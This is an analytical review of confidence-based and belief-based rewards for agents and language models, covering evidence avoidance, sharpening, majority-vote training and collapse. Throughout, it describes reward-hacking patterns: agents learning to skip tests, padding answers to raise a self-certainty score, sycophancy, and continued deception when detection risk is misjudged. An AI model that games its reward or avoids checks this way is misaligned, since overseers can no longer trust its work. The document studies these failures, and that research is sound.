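In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) gave agents an extra reward for each observation, equal to the expected fall in entropy. On an eight-by-eight grid task, these agents succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for agents that planned equally far ahead without the extra reward. In another test environment, where the penalty for a wrong answer was only as large as the reward for a right one, the agents gathered more evidence than was worthwhile. All of the agents were calibrated, because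 they calculated their beliefs from a correct model of how their observations arose, so these results are weak evidence about how an overconfident language model would behave.

Other designers want to increase uncertainty, as in the covert and privacy-preserving control that Molloy mentions. Most rewards that peak at the greatest uncertainty are concave, and a calibrated agent with a concave reward avoids evidence.

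A reward for certainty can also discourage an agent from gathering evidence if the reward has a threshold. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) describes a system that tracks a visitor's location and receives a reward whenever its highest probability exceeds a set level. Suppose the level is 0.9 and the available test is 70% accurate. An agent at 85% has no reward yet, and taking the test gives it a 64% chance of getting one. An agent at 92% already has the reward and would have a 33% chance of losing it by taking the same test. The agent therefore gathers evidence until it passes the threshold, and then has a reason to stop. A developer who rewards a coding agent for being "at least 90% sure" would create this incentive even if the agent were perfectly calibrated.

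### How much avoidance can a calibrated agent show?

Concave rewards could explain why people refuse medical information. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 1998 study by Caryn Lerman and colleagues, in which 46% of the people who had given blood for a genetic test of susceptibility to breast cancer declined to learn the results. If people's comfort is a concave function of the probability they assign to being healthy, declining gives them more comfort on average. But Eliaz and Spiegler prove that this kind of explanation can account for only a narrow range of behavior if people follow Bayes' rule.

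Adding a multiple of *p* to a reward does not change which tests are worth taking, because the belief after a test, *p*′, equals *p* on average, whatever the test. An agent with the reward *p*² does better when it believes that the program works, and one with the reward (1 − *p*)² does better when it believes that the program is broken. But (1 − *p*)² equals *p*² − 2*p* + 1, which differs from *p*² only by a multiple of *p* and a constant, so the two agents choose the same tests. Akerlof and Dickens, who modelled the worker in a hazardous job, wrote that people choose sources likely to confirm the beliefs they desire. In a model with Bayes' rule, however, those choices would not reveal which belief a person desired.

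The model also rules out some changes of attitude. No reward for beliefs can make a patient want the most accurate test available when almost sure of being healthy but avoid such tests when almost sure of being ill, even though this pattern sounds natural. Suppose a patient who is 99% sure of being healthy takes a screening test that flags every ill patient and 1% of healthy ones. If flagged, the patient would be about 50% sure of being healthy. A patient who prefers a perfect test to this one must value being 50% sure less than an even gamble between being certain of health and being certain of illness. The same argument applies to screening tests that lead to other beliefs, so the patient must also prefer the perfect test when starting from 50%, 10%, or any other level of confidence.

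A third example is a student choosing between thesis advisers. A lenient adviser always praises good work and sometimes praises bad work. A tough one always criticises bad work and sometimes criticises good work. A student who hopes that the thesis is good might rank the lenient adviser first, an honest one second and the tough one last. Eliaz and Spiegler show that the model can't produce this ranking at every starting belief above one half. A student who follows Bayes' rule knows that a lenient adviser gives praise more often, and so gives that praise less weight.

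Eliaz and Spiegler recommend dropping the assumption that people follow Bayes' rule, rather than concluding that feelings about beliefs are unimportant. For example, if someone treats every source as perfectly reliable, a flattering source raises that person's confidence on average, and their choice of source then reveals which beliefs they value.

Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, explores a departure from Bayes' rule in which a person works out the objective probabilities and then tilts them towards a preferred outcome, as in Caplin and Leahy's model, with KL divergence as the penalty. With two outcomes, the person's reward after the best possible distortion is ln(*p*e^*v* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the objective probability of the good outcome and *v* is the value of believing in it. This function is concave in *p*, so evidence lowers the reward on average.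 With *v* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, the reward is 0.62 without a test but averages 0.5 with a perfect one, because the person can't distort a belief that is certain.

A person who knows about the distortion needs a larger benefit to look at more informative evidence. For a normally distributed quantity, Bronnikov finds that this person will look only if the evidence brings some other benefit of at least α²λσ²/2, where α is the strength of the wish, σ² is the variance of the prior belief, and λ is the share of that variance that the evidence removes. If α and σ² both equal 1, evidence that removes half the variance has to bring a benefit of 0.25, and evidence that removes 90% of it a benefit of 0.45. A person who distorts beliefs without knowing it looks whenever the benefit is not negative.

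If the reward depends on changes in belief, the outcome an agent hopes for can also affect whether it seeks or avoids evidence. Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, assume that people enjoy good news and dislike bad news, and that several small pieces of news affect them more than one large piece. Suppose a program works only if it passes two checks, each with a one-half chance. The probability that it works starts at 25%, rises to 50% after one pass, and drops to zero after any failure. Suppose also that an agent's reward for each piece of news is the square root of the change in its belief, counted as negative for bad news. An agent that hopes the program works gets an average reward of 0 if it watches the checks one at a time and −0.16 if it learns only the final result. For an agent that hopes the program is broken, the averages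 are 0 and +0.16. The first agent therefore prefers to watch and the second prefers to wait, although both have accurate beliefs throughout. A developer who rewards each step by how much it raised the agent's confidence could create preferences like these, unless the reward is proportional to the change. In that case the total reward depends only on the difference between final and initial confidence, and a calibrated agent has no preference between watching and waiting.

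### An overconfident agent learns not to check

So far the agent's beliefs have matched the facts, at least before any distortion. Language models' beliefs are often inaccurate even before any distortion, as with the overconfident coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied.

Suppose that whenever an agent finishes a certain kind of program, it says it is 90% sure the program works, although only 60% of these programs do. It can run a test with 70% accuracy, and it applies Bayes' rule correctly to the result. A pass raises its confidence to 95.5% and a failure lowers it to 79.4%. The agent expects a pass 66% of the time, which would leave its average confidence at 90%. But fewer programs work than it thinks, so only 54% pass, and its confidence after the test averages 88.1%.

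If the reward equals the agent's confidence, runs with a test therefore earn less on average than runs without one. A training algorithm compares the rewards that runs actually received, so it reinforces runs in which the agent's program passed the test and discourages runs in which it failed. The second effect is larger, so over many runs the agent learns not to test, which it would not have predicted from its own calculations.

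A short formula gives the size of the effect. Let π be the true frequency with which the claim holds. The average change in confidence is

(π − *p*) × (average *p*′ when the claim is true − average *p*′ when it is false).

The second bracket is positive for any informative test, so the sign of the average change in confidence depends only on whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. In the example, the brackets are −0.3 and 0.064, and average confidence falls by 0.019. A perfect test makes the second bracket equal to 1, so average confidence falls to the true probability.

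Training on this reward would have the opposite effect on an underconfident agent, encouraging it to check its claims. If the agent is 60% sure of a claim and right 90% of the time, the same test raises its confidence in the claim to 64.6% on average.

The distinction between a fixed claim and any answer matters again when the test is good. For the agent that is 90% sure and right 60% of the time, average confidence after a test is as follows.

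| Accuracy of the test | Average confidence in "the program works" | Average confidence in the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 70% | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 95% | 0.718 | 0.865 |
| 99% | 0.631 | 0.966 |
| 100% | 0.600 | 1.000 |

When an agent is rewarded for confidence in the fixed claim, a more accurate test lowers its expected reward more. If the reward is instead for confidence in any answer, a moderately accurate test lowers the expected reward, because a failure leaves the agent unsure which of the two answers is right, but a nearly perfect test raises it. A coding agent with this second reward might learn to skip an unreliable test and still run a decisive one.

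Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, reaches a similar prediction by a different route. He proposes that agents choose goals by how much better than expected things will turn out. In reinforcement learning, a prediction error is the difference between the reward an agent receives, together with what it now expects to follow, and what it expected before. If the agent's estimates stay fixed, the discounted sum of its future prediction errors is

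*U* = *V* − *V̂*,

where *V* is the reward it will really get on average and *V̂* is its estimate. An optimist has a negative *U* and tends to avoid actions, such as gathering information, that might expose the optimism. A pessimist has a positive *U* and seeks information.

The two accounts agree about which agents avoid evidence but differ about what the agent gains. Gershman's agent is rewarded for surprise and not for remaining confident, so inflating every estimate does not help it. The coding agent is rewarded for confidence, so inflating its estimates can help it. An agent could expect to be disappointed and still keep the estimate that will disappoint it if a second process had learned from past errors to predict the disappointment. The training algorithm in the calibration example could also do this, and it needs only the rewards.

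Gershman applies the theory to an experiment in which pigeons chose between an option that always gave food and a worse one that gave food half the time. They preferred the worse option when coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. He suggests that the pigeons underestimated the food's value because it arrived after a delay, which made the informative light a pleasant surprise. This fits other evidence that the preference is strongest when the delay is long, but the underestimate is an assumption he adds to explain the choice.

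### Wrong beliefs that the agent's behaviour never tests

Once the coding agent stops checking, it stops producing the evidence that could correct it. This can happen without a belief-based reward. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) models agents that learn from the results of their own actions but can't represent the world correctly. Its main example is sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

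Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honest correction 80% of the time, but the agent's model of users assumes that the two rates must add up to 100%. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and concludes that honesty would earn only 40%. It keeps agreeing and never discovers its mistake, because it never tries honesty. An agent that started out honest would see 80% approval and stay honest. With these numbers, an agent that agrees more than 75% of the time settles into agreement, and one that agrees less often settles into honesty.

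Xu and colleagues derive a more general version for an agent deciding whether to deceive someone. If it never tries deception, it learns nothing about the chance of getting caught, so any belief it could hold about that risk remains consistent with its experience. They also describe a similar-looking case in which the agent has plenty of evidence but its model can't represent what the evidence shows. An agent that does deceive may get caught 40% of the time but be unable to represent a risk above 20%. It then settles on 20%, the closest value available, and may continue deceiving.

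These results limit what an observer can infer when an agent holds a false belief it has not tested. The sycophantic agent is rewarded only for what users do. It gains nothing from the belief itself and does not avoid evidence to protect it. To establish motivated reasoning, a researcher would need to show that rewarding the belief made the agent avoid evidence more often.

### Planned and reinforced avoidance

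An agent might avoid a test because it predicts that the result would lower its reward, or out of a habit it learned because training reinforced runs without tests. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the overconfident agent's own predictions would not lead it to avoid the test. Suppose it is rewarded for low entropy. It expects the 70% accurate test to reduce its entropy from 0.47 to 0.43 bits, but the test actually raises its average entropy to 0.48 bits. An agent that planned for this reward would therefore run the test, while training would teach it not to.

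To plan to avoid evidence, the agent would have to know that its confidence was too high and keep it anyway, like the self-aware person in Bronnikov's model. A language model may be able to do this. If the reward uses stated confidence, the model can state 90% while its decisions reflect a more accurate estimate, as the decisions in Yamin and colleagues' medical tests did.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement usually doesn't produce an agent that pursues reward. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these were probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reinforcement, but it has never been reinforced for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to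 seize it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

For the coding agent, this argument favours habit as the explanation. Training would strengthen whatever came before the high reward, such as declaring the program finished straight after writing it. The agent would not need to think about its confidence or want to protect it.

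Several researchers disagreed with Turner in the comments. Paul Christiano replied that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and that training will select for whatever earns more. Jacob Cannell argued that an agent able to foresee how a reward would change it could also foresee the reward itself, and would pursue it unless something else mattered more to it. Steve Byrnes partly defended Turner. He argued that if reward and success went together early in training, an agent might come to want either or both, and that a capable agent that wanted success could then avoid experiences that would change its goal.

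Lukas Finnveden's reply is the most relevant to belief-based rewards. He found Byrnes's story plausible if reward and success differ only in extreme situations, such as when the agent seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if they differ slightly all the time, because an agent that thinks about the reward can then almost always do a little better. A reward for confidence differs from success on every task where the agent is miscalibrated, so it gives the agent constant practice in telling the two apart. That makes planned avoidance more likely than it would be with a reward for working programs.

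In 2023 Turner limited his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a learned model of the world. He had said from the start that he had not analysed what happens when the training begins with a language model. Such a model's earlier training data already includes a lot of text about rewards. His argument therefore doesn't rule out planning in the systems discussed here, although it shows that avoidance can arise without planning.

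What a developer should do depends on whether the agent avoids evidence out of habit or by planning. The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes choosing actions to reach a target from being shaped by feedback, and notes that only the first continues after training ends. A coding agent with a reinforced habit of skipping tests would keep skipping them after deployment, when nobody is calculating a reward. Telling it that confidence is no longer rewarded might change nothing. An agent that planned its avoidance would probably change its behavior when told this, but it would probably also exploit ways to protect its confidence that never came up in training.

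### Do people avoid evidence as the theory predicts?

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited illness, and a child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it. A genetic test can settle the question years before symptoms appear. Gershman reports that Emily Oster and colleagues (2013) found that people at risk tend to underestimate the danger and avoid the test. The calibration argument predicts this. If people with a 50% chance of being healthy believe it is 80%, a perfect test will reduce their average confidence that they are healthy to 50%. Oster and colleagues favoured Brunnermeier and Parker's model of optimism. The finding is consistent with both explanations, and also with a concave reward, which would lead even well-informed people to decline the test.

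Gershman reports that in a 2011 study by David Eil and Justin Rao, people tended to avoid information about their own intelligence or attractiveness after a hint that it might lower their expectations. This resembles the patient who wants tests only when they are likely to bring good news, a pattern that Eliaz and Spiegler showed to be incompatible with Bayes' rule. The match isn't exact, because their proof depends on what people do when they are almost certain. Overconfidence is a simple explanation if people did not take the hint seriously enough. Someone who has dismissed a bad sign has too high an opinion of themselves and can expect more bad news.

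In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied how people avoid learning how their choices affect someone else. Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, about three quarters took the $5. In another version, the other person's payments were hidden, and taking $6 was equally likely to hurt or help that person. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but a little under half did not, and more participants took the $6 than in the first version.

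The way the reward depends on belief can explain this. Overconfidence can't easily explain it, because the participants knew that the odds were even. Suppose that knowingly hurting the other person feels as bad as losing $3. If guilt is proportional to the probability of harm, taking $6 without looking is worth $4.50. Someone who looks can take $6 when it is harmless and $5 when it isn't, which averages $5.50, so looking is better. But if a 50% chance of harm feels only as bad as losing 30 cents, taking $6 without looking is worth $5.70. Not looking is then better, because being unsure halves the expected harm but cuts the guilt to a tenth.

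## How a reward for confidence strengthens answers the model already prefers

A language model that answers a mathematics question without tools has no new evidence to seek or avoid, unlike a coding agent, which can run tests. Rewarding the model for its own confidence can still change how likely it is to give each answer. This training usually causes sharpening, which means that probability concentrates on the answers the model was already most likely to give.

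### The formulas and one update

He et al. collected the formulas that developers have used as rewards. In the table below, an answer has *T* tokens and the vocabulary has *V* tokens. At step *t*, the model gives token *v* probability πₜ(*v*) and writes token *y*ₜ.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ (1/*V*) ln[1/(*V*·πₜ(*v*))] |
| Token entropy | (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ πₜ(*v*) ln πₜ(*v*) |
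| Sequence probability | the product of πₜ(*y*ₜ) over all *T* tokens |
| Average log-probability | (1/*T*) Σₜ ln πₜ(*y*ₜ) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most frequent one in *N* attempts, otherwise 0 |

None of the reward formulas uses the correct answer. The token-entropy reward is negative entropy, so its maximum is zero, while self-certainty has no upper limit. With a vocabulary of two tokens, raising the favoured one from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.05 to the entropy reward and 1.15 to self-certainty. Sequence probability favours short answers. Ten tokens at 90% each give a reward of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, although the average log-probability is the same.

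Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and its reward is the probability of the answer it gives. Over many attempts, the average reward is 0.38. The reward for A is 0.12 above this average, while the rewards for B and C are 0.08 and 0.18 below it. An update called the natural policy gradient multiplies each of these differences by a step size, multiplies the answer's probability by the exponential of the result, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 56%, 27% and 17%, and the entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.41 bits. In the next round, the reward for A is higher because its probability has risen.

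Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that three of these rewards lower the policy's entropy. This follows directly for the token-entropy reward, because its average is the negative of the entropy. The proofs for self-certainty and average log-probability assume that the model stores a separate adjustable score for every token in every context. A small update then lowers entropy if it raises the scores of likelier tokens more than those of the others. Under self-certainty, each token's score changes in proportion to πₜ(*v*) − 1/*V*, so scores rise for tokens with more than an equal share of the probability and fall for those with less. The proof for average log-probability also assumes the natural policy gradient. Real networks use the same parameters for every question, so interactions between questions can change this tendency.

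### Three votes on one question

A majority vote is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives A with probability *p*. It makes three attempts, and each attempt that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. If all three agree, none of them beats the average, so the update changes nothing. A 2–1 vote for A has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and raises the log-odds of A, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by a fixed amount. A 2–1 vote for B has probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)² and lowers them by the same amount. On average, therefore, the log-odds move at a rate proportional to

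*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that other common versions of the training algorithm give the same expression, multiplied by a constant.

If *p* is 0.6, A wins 2–1 in 43% of votes and B wins 2–1 in 29%, so the rate is positive and *p* rises towards 1. If *p* is 0.4, the rate is negative and *p* falls towards 0. At exactly 0.5 the two pushes balance, but any small lead grows. *p* changes more slowly near 0 or 1 because almost every vote is unanimous. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that the direction is the same for any odd number of attempts above one. For questions with many possible answers, *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that the average dynamics of a similar procedure lead to the single answer that was most likely at the start, even if most attempts initially gave other answers.

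### Higher accuracy without new knowledge

Suppose the model answers 100 such questions. On 70 of them it gives the correct answer with probability 0.6, and on the other 30 with probability 0.4. Its average accuracy is 54%, because 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 54. Sharpening raises the probability of a correct answer to 1 in the first group and lowers it to 0 in the second. Accuracy rises to 70%, and the model becomes certain of 30 wrong answers. The average reward rises from 0.76 to 1.

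The model has learned nothing about the questions. Before training, anyone could have asked the model each question many times, taken its most frequent answer and scored 70%. Training lets the model reach that score with one attempt per question, which can explain why accuracy improves early on.

Calibration improves at first too. The model starts out underconfident because it gives its most likely answers 60% probability, but 70% of them are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy at 70%, but the reward keeps rising until confidence reaches 100%.

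If the proportions are reversed, so that the favourite is right on only 30 questions, the same training lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%. The reward rises from 0.76 to 1 in both cases, so a developer without an answer key could not use it to tell them apart.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot stop

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the new policy from a reference policy π₀, such as the starting model. If the reward *r*(*y*) for each answer stays fixed, the best policy is

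π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

This is Caplin and Leahy's formula for wishful belief, with 1/β in place of θ. Their wishful thinker shifts an objective observer's probabilities towards pleasant outcomes, while a model rewarded by majority vote shifts its own earlier probabilities towards the answer that was already most probable.

Suppose β is 1 and the majority answer, which starts at 60%, has a fixed reward of 1. Its odds rise from 1.5 to 4.1, and its probability stops at 80%. He et al. prove a stronger result for training that measures the penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. That penalty limits the size of each step but not how far the policy can move in total. If every round reached its optimum, the odds would multiply by exp(1/β) each time, and the probability would rise from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%, and eventually approach certainty.

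The theorem assumes that the most frequent answer never changes and that every update makes some progress. In a test of the theorem on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 attempts per update, the most frequent answer's share of attempts rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

A fixed reference does not guarantee moderation either, because the reward changes with the policy. With three votes, an attempt that gives A earns on average 2*p* − 1 more than one that gives B, where *p* is the current probability of A. Suppose A starts at 60% and β is 0.2. The initial advantage of 0.2 would raise A to 80% if it stayed fixed. But at 80% the advantage is 0.6, which raises the probability further and increases the advantage again, until A settles at 99.5%.

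The same reference and penalty also allow the opposite outcome. If a run of unlucky votes pushed A down to 1%, the reward would favour B strongly enough to keep A there.

The feedback is easiest to see when the reward is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the rewards stay at their starting values, the best policy raises each original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. If training recalculates the rewards as the policy changes, the power is β/(β − 1) when β is above 1. With two possible answers and β = 2, an answer at 60% rises to 65% under fixed rewards and 69% under recalculated ones. When β is 1 or less, the penalty is too weak to stop the feedback, and the model becomes certain.

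### Chance and shared parameters

The calculation for three votes gives an average. When *p* is 0.6, B still wins a majority of the three votes 35% of the time. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) models training as a race between the two leading answers. A few early votes decide the race, because once an answer is clearly ahead, the reward widens its lead. In one simulated question with two close leaders, the answer that started second won 30% of the runs. Such upsets are more likely when the initial gap is small or the updates are large.

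If upsets happened on 10% of the questions in the earlier example, final accuracy would be 66% instead of 70%. Sharpening would then make the model certain of a few answers it did not originally prefer.

Hwang and colleagues also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions with ten options, mostly one question at a time. Their simulation, run before training, predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model they fitted to the outcomes afterwards. On the 1,792 questions where training continued after one answer reached 95%, no other answer overtook it.

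Training on many questions together changes the outcome, because an update for one question also affects the others. When Hwang and colleagues trained 64 questions together, the initial favourite won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without this sharing. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that sharing can make majority voting more accurate than the theory for single questions suggests. At practical batch sizes, a question's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong vote does little to strengthen its own error. The damage depends on whether wrong votes on different questions push the model in the same direction.

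In the five models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors from wrong majority votes mostly pointed in unrelated directions and cancelled out, while the useful part of the updates added up. To test this explanation, they corrupted rewards based on an answer key. Reversing 30% of the rewards at random left the average direction of training unchanged, but reversing about the same share according to response length turned the average update more than 90 degrees away from the correct direction. A self-certainty reward also did worse than majority voting, since it favours confident responses on every question and so its errors are related.

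Wilson and colleagues then trained one model by majority vote and tested it on hard problems that were not in its training set. The original model's most frequent answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates, the trained model's most frequent answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed. Sharpening adds no knowledge for one question in isolation, but training on many questions can transfer a skill from some to others. In the example with 100 questions, this could correct some of the 30 errors.

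Training with an answer key still worked better. On a set of 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of the model's most frequent answers from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority voting. The training runs were short and used a single Qwen model. Models in that family can improve even when their rewards are unrelated to correctness.

### Why many questions can collapse onto one answer

Shared parameters can also cause training to collapse. He and colleagues found that majority-vote training was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In extreme cases, a model gives the same answer to every problem. Sharpening the answers to each problem separately cannot explain why the number of problems matters. Ding proposes that it matters because the model's preferences on individual problems grow at a different speed from a preference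 shared across problems.

In Ding's model, there are *N* questions with two possible answers, yes and no. Half of the questions initially lean towards yes and half towards no. The log-odds of yes on question *i* are

*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*,

where *u*ᵢ belongs to that question alone, *v* is common to all of them, and λ sets how strongly *v* affects each answer. In a language model, *v* could be a general preference for a particular number or format. Each *u*ᵢ receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, so individual questions sharpen more slowly as *N* grows. The shared *v* receives the signal from every question, so its growth does not slow down.

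At first the pushes on *v* cancel. If the probability of yes is 60% on half the questions and 40% on the rest, the formula for three votes gives rates of +0.048 and −0.048. If random votes then nudge *v* upwards, so that the probabilities become 62% and 42%, the rates become +0.057 and −0.039, and their average pushes *v* further towards yes. When the model is more confident, the average can push *v* back instead. If the probabilities start at 90% and 10%, a nudge to 91% and 11% gives rates of +0.067 and −0.076, which lower *v*.

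The boundary lies where the rate is greatest, at probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.79. While the questions are between these values, a small shared preference grows. Sharpening eventually moves them out of this unstable range, but with more questions it takes longer, and the shared preference may by then be strong enough to overturn half the answers. Ding estimates the critical number of questions as

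*N* ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)]).

Here δ is the size of the initial random nudge, *a* is the initial log-odds of each question's favourite answer, *F*(*a*) is the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) at that point, and *F*\* is its maximum, about 0.096. If λ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and *a* = 0.5 (so each favourite starts at 62%), the critical number is about 900.

In simulations with the same λ and *a*, the critical number of questions was 536. The formula leaves out a constant, and in the simulations δ comes from random sampling rather than being set by hand. The initial favourites were correct on 80% of the questions. Accuracy stayed near 80% with fewer questions than the critical number, but with more it fell to 50% while the reward rose almost to 1. Increasing λ from 0.035 to 0.28 reduced the critical number from 5,750 to 60, close to the predicted dependence on 1/λ². When every question started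 outside the unstable range, no answer flipped, even in much longer training.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network trained briefly on correct answers, then only on majority votes. In one version, Ding arranged the network's output so that any preference common to all questions cancelled out. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. After Ding added a strong shared bias, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that a shared preference can cause collapse, since the experiment removed it and then put it back.

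The theory was less successful at predicting when a particular network would collapse. Using measurements from before majority-vote training, Ding's best method correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse in 71% of the conditions tested, slightly below the 73% that always predicting collapse would have achieved. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though the theory predicted almost no growth in its shared preference. In some networks, training changed how strongly the questions affected one another, which the theory treats as fixed. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory is only a plausible explanation of what He and colleagues found.

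Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors cancel is compatible with this account. They followed training for only 20 updates, which may be too few for Ding's shared preference to grow from the tiny random imbalance it starts as. They also found that errors from successive updates had a small component in common and accumulated slightly faster than purely random errors would.

To counter a shared preference, Ding tried a bonus for the entropy of the answers pooled across questions. The bonus is highest when yes and no are equally common overall, so the model can still become certain about each question. In the simulations, a weight of at least one half prevented collapse at every size tested and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a weight of one half or more, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network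 gave confident answers, balanced between yes and no, that followed an arbitrary rule. Suppressing the general preference for one answer had not stopped other shared patterns from growing. The bonus would also be a poor choice if most of the correct answers were yes.

### Is sharpening motivated reasoning?

One reason not to call this motivated reasoning is that the reward does not favour any conclusion in advance. If the model had started at 40% instead of 60%, the same reward would have made it certain of the opposite answer. This looks more like confirmation bias, a term machine-learning researchers have used. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Eric Arazo and colleagues on "confirmation bias" in classifiers that learn from their own guesses. *Co-RL* calls the process "self-confirming dynamics".

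The theory also leaves out reasoning and treats an answer as a single choice. A majority vote rewards a careful derivation and a careless one equally if they reach the same answer. In He and colleagues' theorem, the chains of thought that lead to the winning answer keep their relative frequencies, so training does not select for bad arguments.

The case for calling this motivated reasoning is that the model becomes certain because certainty raises its reward. Confirmation bias can occur without any gain, but here a model that is 60% confident in an answer would stay at 60% without the reward. The model also receives no new evidence about the question. A consistent reasoner at 60% could not expect to reach 100%, because that would violate the martingale property, which requires its expected future confidence to equal its current confidence.

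"Motivated" fairly describes the extra certainty, which the reward explains, but not the choice of answer, which comes from the model's earlier preferences and some luck. Whether the reasoning also becomes motivated depends on how the trained model treats evidence, and a test that only measures how far its confidence falls could mislead. Suppose a model sees evidence that is ten times as likely if its answer is wrong as if it is right. Under Bayes' rule, a model that is 60% confident should fall to 13%, but one that training has pushed to 99.9% should fall only to 99%. The second model would seem to be explaining the evidence away even if it had weighed the evidence correctly. To detect motivated reasoning, a researcher would have to check whether the model judges the same evidence to be weaker when it counts against the favoured answer than when it supports it.

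## What happened when language models were trained on their own confidence

In theory, a reward for confidence should first make a model more accurate and then leave it certain of its remaining mistakes, or make its accuracy collapse. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 showed accuracy both rising and collapsing. Most used mathematics problems, because researchers could hide the answers during training and then use them to measure accuracy. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and AMC and AIME are American school competitions, with AIME the harder of the two. GPQA asks multiple-choice science questions at PhD level.

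### Large gains without an answer key

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for giving the answer that won a majority vote among its own 64 attempts at a question. Training used 32 of those attempts. The researchers trained and tested on the same questions but never gave the model the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. On GPQA it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Models from other families mostly gained less. On AIME, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

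After training, the model's single attempts were more accurate than the original model's majority votes. Sharpening each question separately could not have produced this gain, because at best it makes the model always give the answer it originally gave most often. Wilson and colleagues also found that training on one set of questions improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on the others, which suggests that some skill transferred between questions.

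Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward and called the method Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems, with seven attempts at each. Its score on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when the model was rewarded for correct answers. With Intuitor, it had already reached 61.8% after ten updates.

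The method also improved the model's programming, although the training problems contained no code. On LiveCodeBench, a test of writing programs, the model's score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while a model trained on the correct answers to the same mathematics problems scored 8.5%. The gain disappeared without a KL penalty, when Intuitor scored only 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, though its mathematics scores hardly changed.

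*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded low token entropy in six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all of which had already been trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME rose from 11.0% to 27.0%. Its average over five tests was 57.7%, compared with 55.9% with a majority-vote reward, 55.5% with Intuitor and 52.8% with random rewards. Confidence and accuracy were most closely related in the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer.

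### Raising certainty without improving the answer

In a variant of Intuitor, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the network directly to increase its certainty about whatever it had written. Certainty rose quickly, and accuracy rose briefly before collapsing. The usual method compares responses and reinforces those the model is more certain about than the others. Direct adjustment skips this comparison, so it can increase certainty about good and bad responses alike.

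In a second experiment, a frozen copy of the original model measured certainty, instead of the model in training, which changes with every update. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its response. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The added problem was easier to be certain about, like the trivial program the coding agent writes, and it raised the score because self-certainty is an average over tokens. If a response has 300 tokens with an average score of 15, adding 300 tokens with a score of 25 raises the average to 20, although the model is no surer of the answer to the original question.

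Zhao and colleagues concluded that a scorer that changes with the model prevents this exploitation, but their results with larger models give some reason for doubt. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one, and training with the usual changing scorer made this worse. The researchers eliminated the problem by simplifying the instructions, making smaller updates and sampling 16 attempts per problem. A changing scorer therefore does not rule out this kind of padding, though a frozen one may make it easier to learn.

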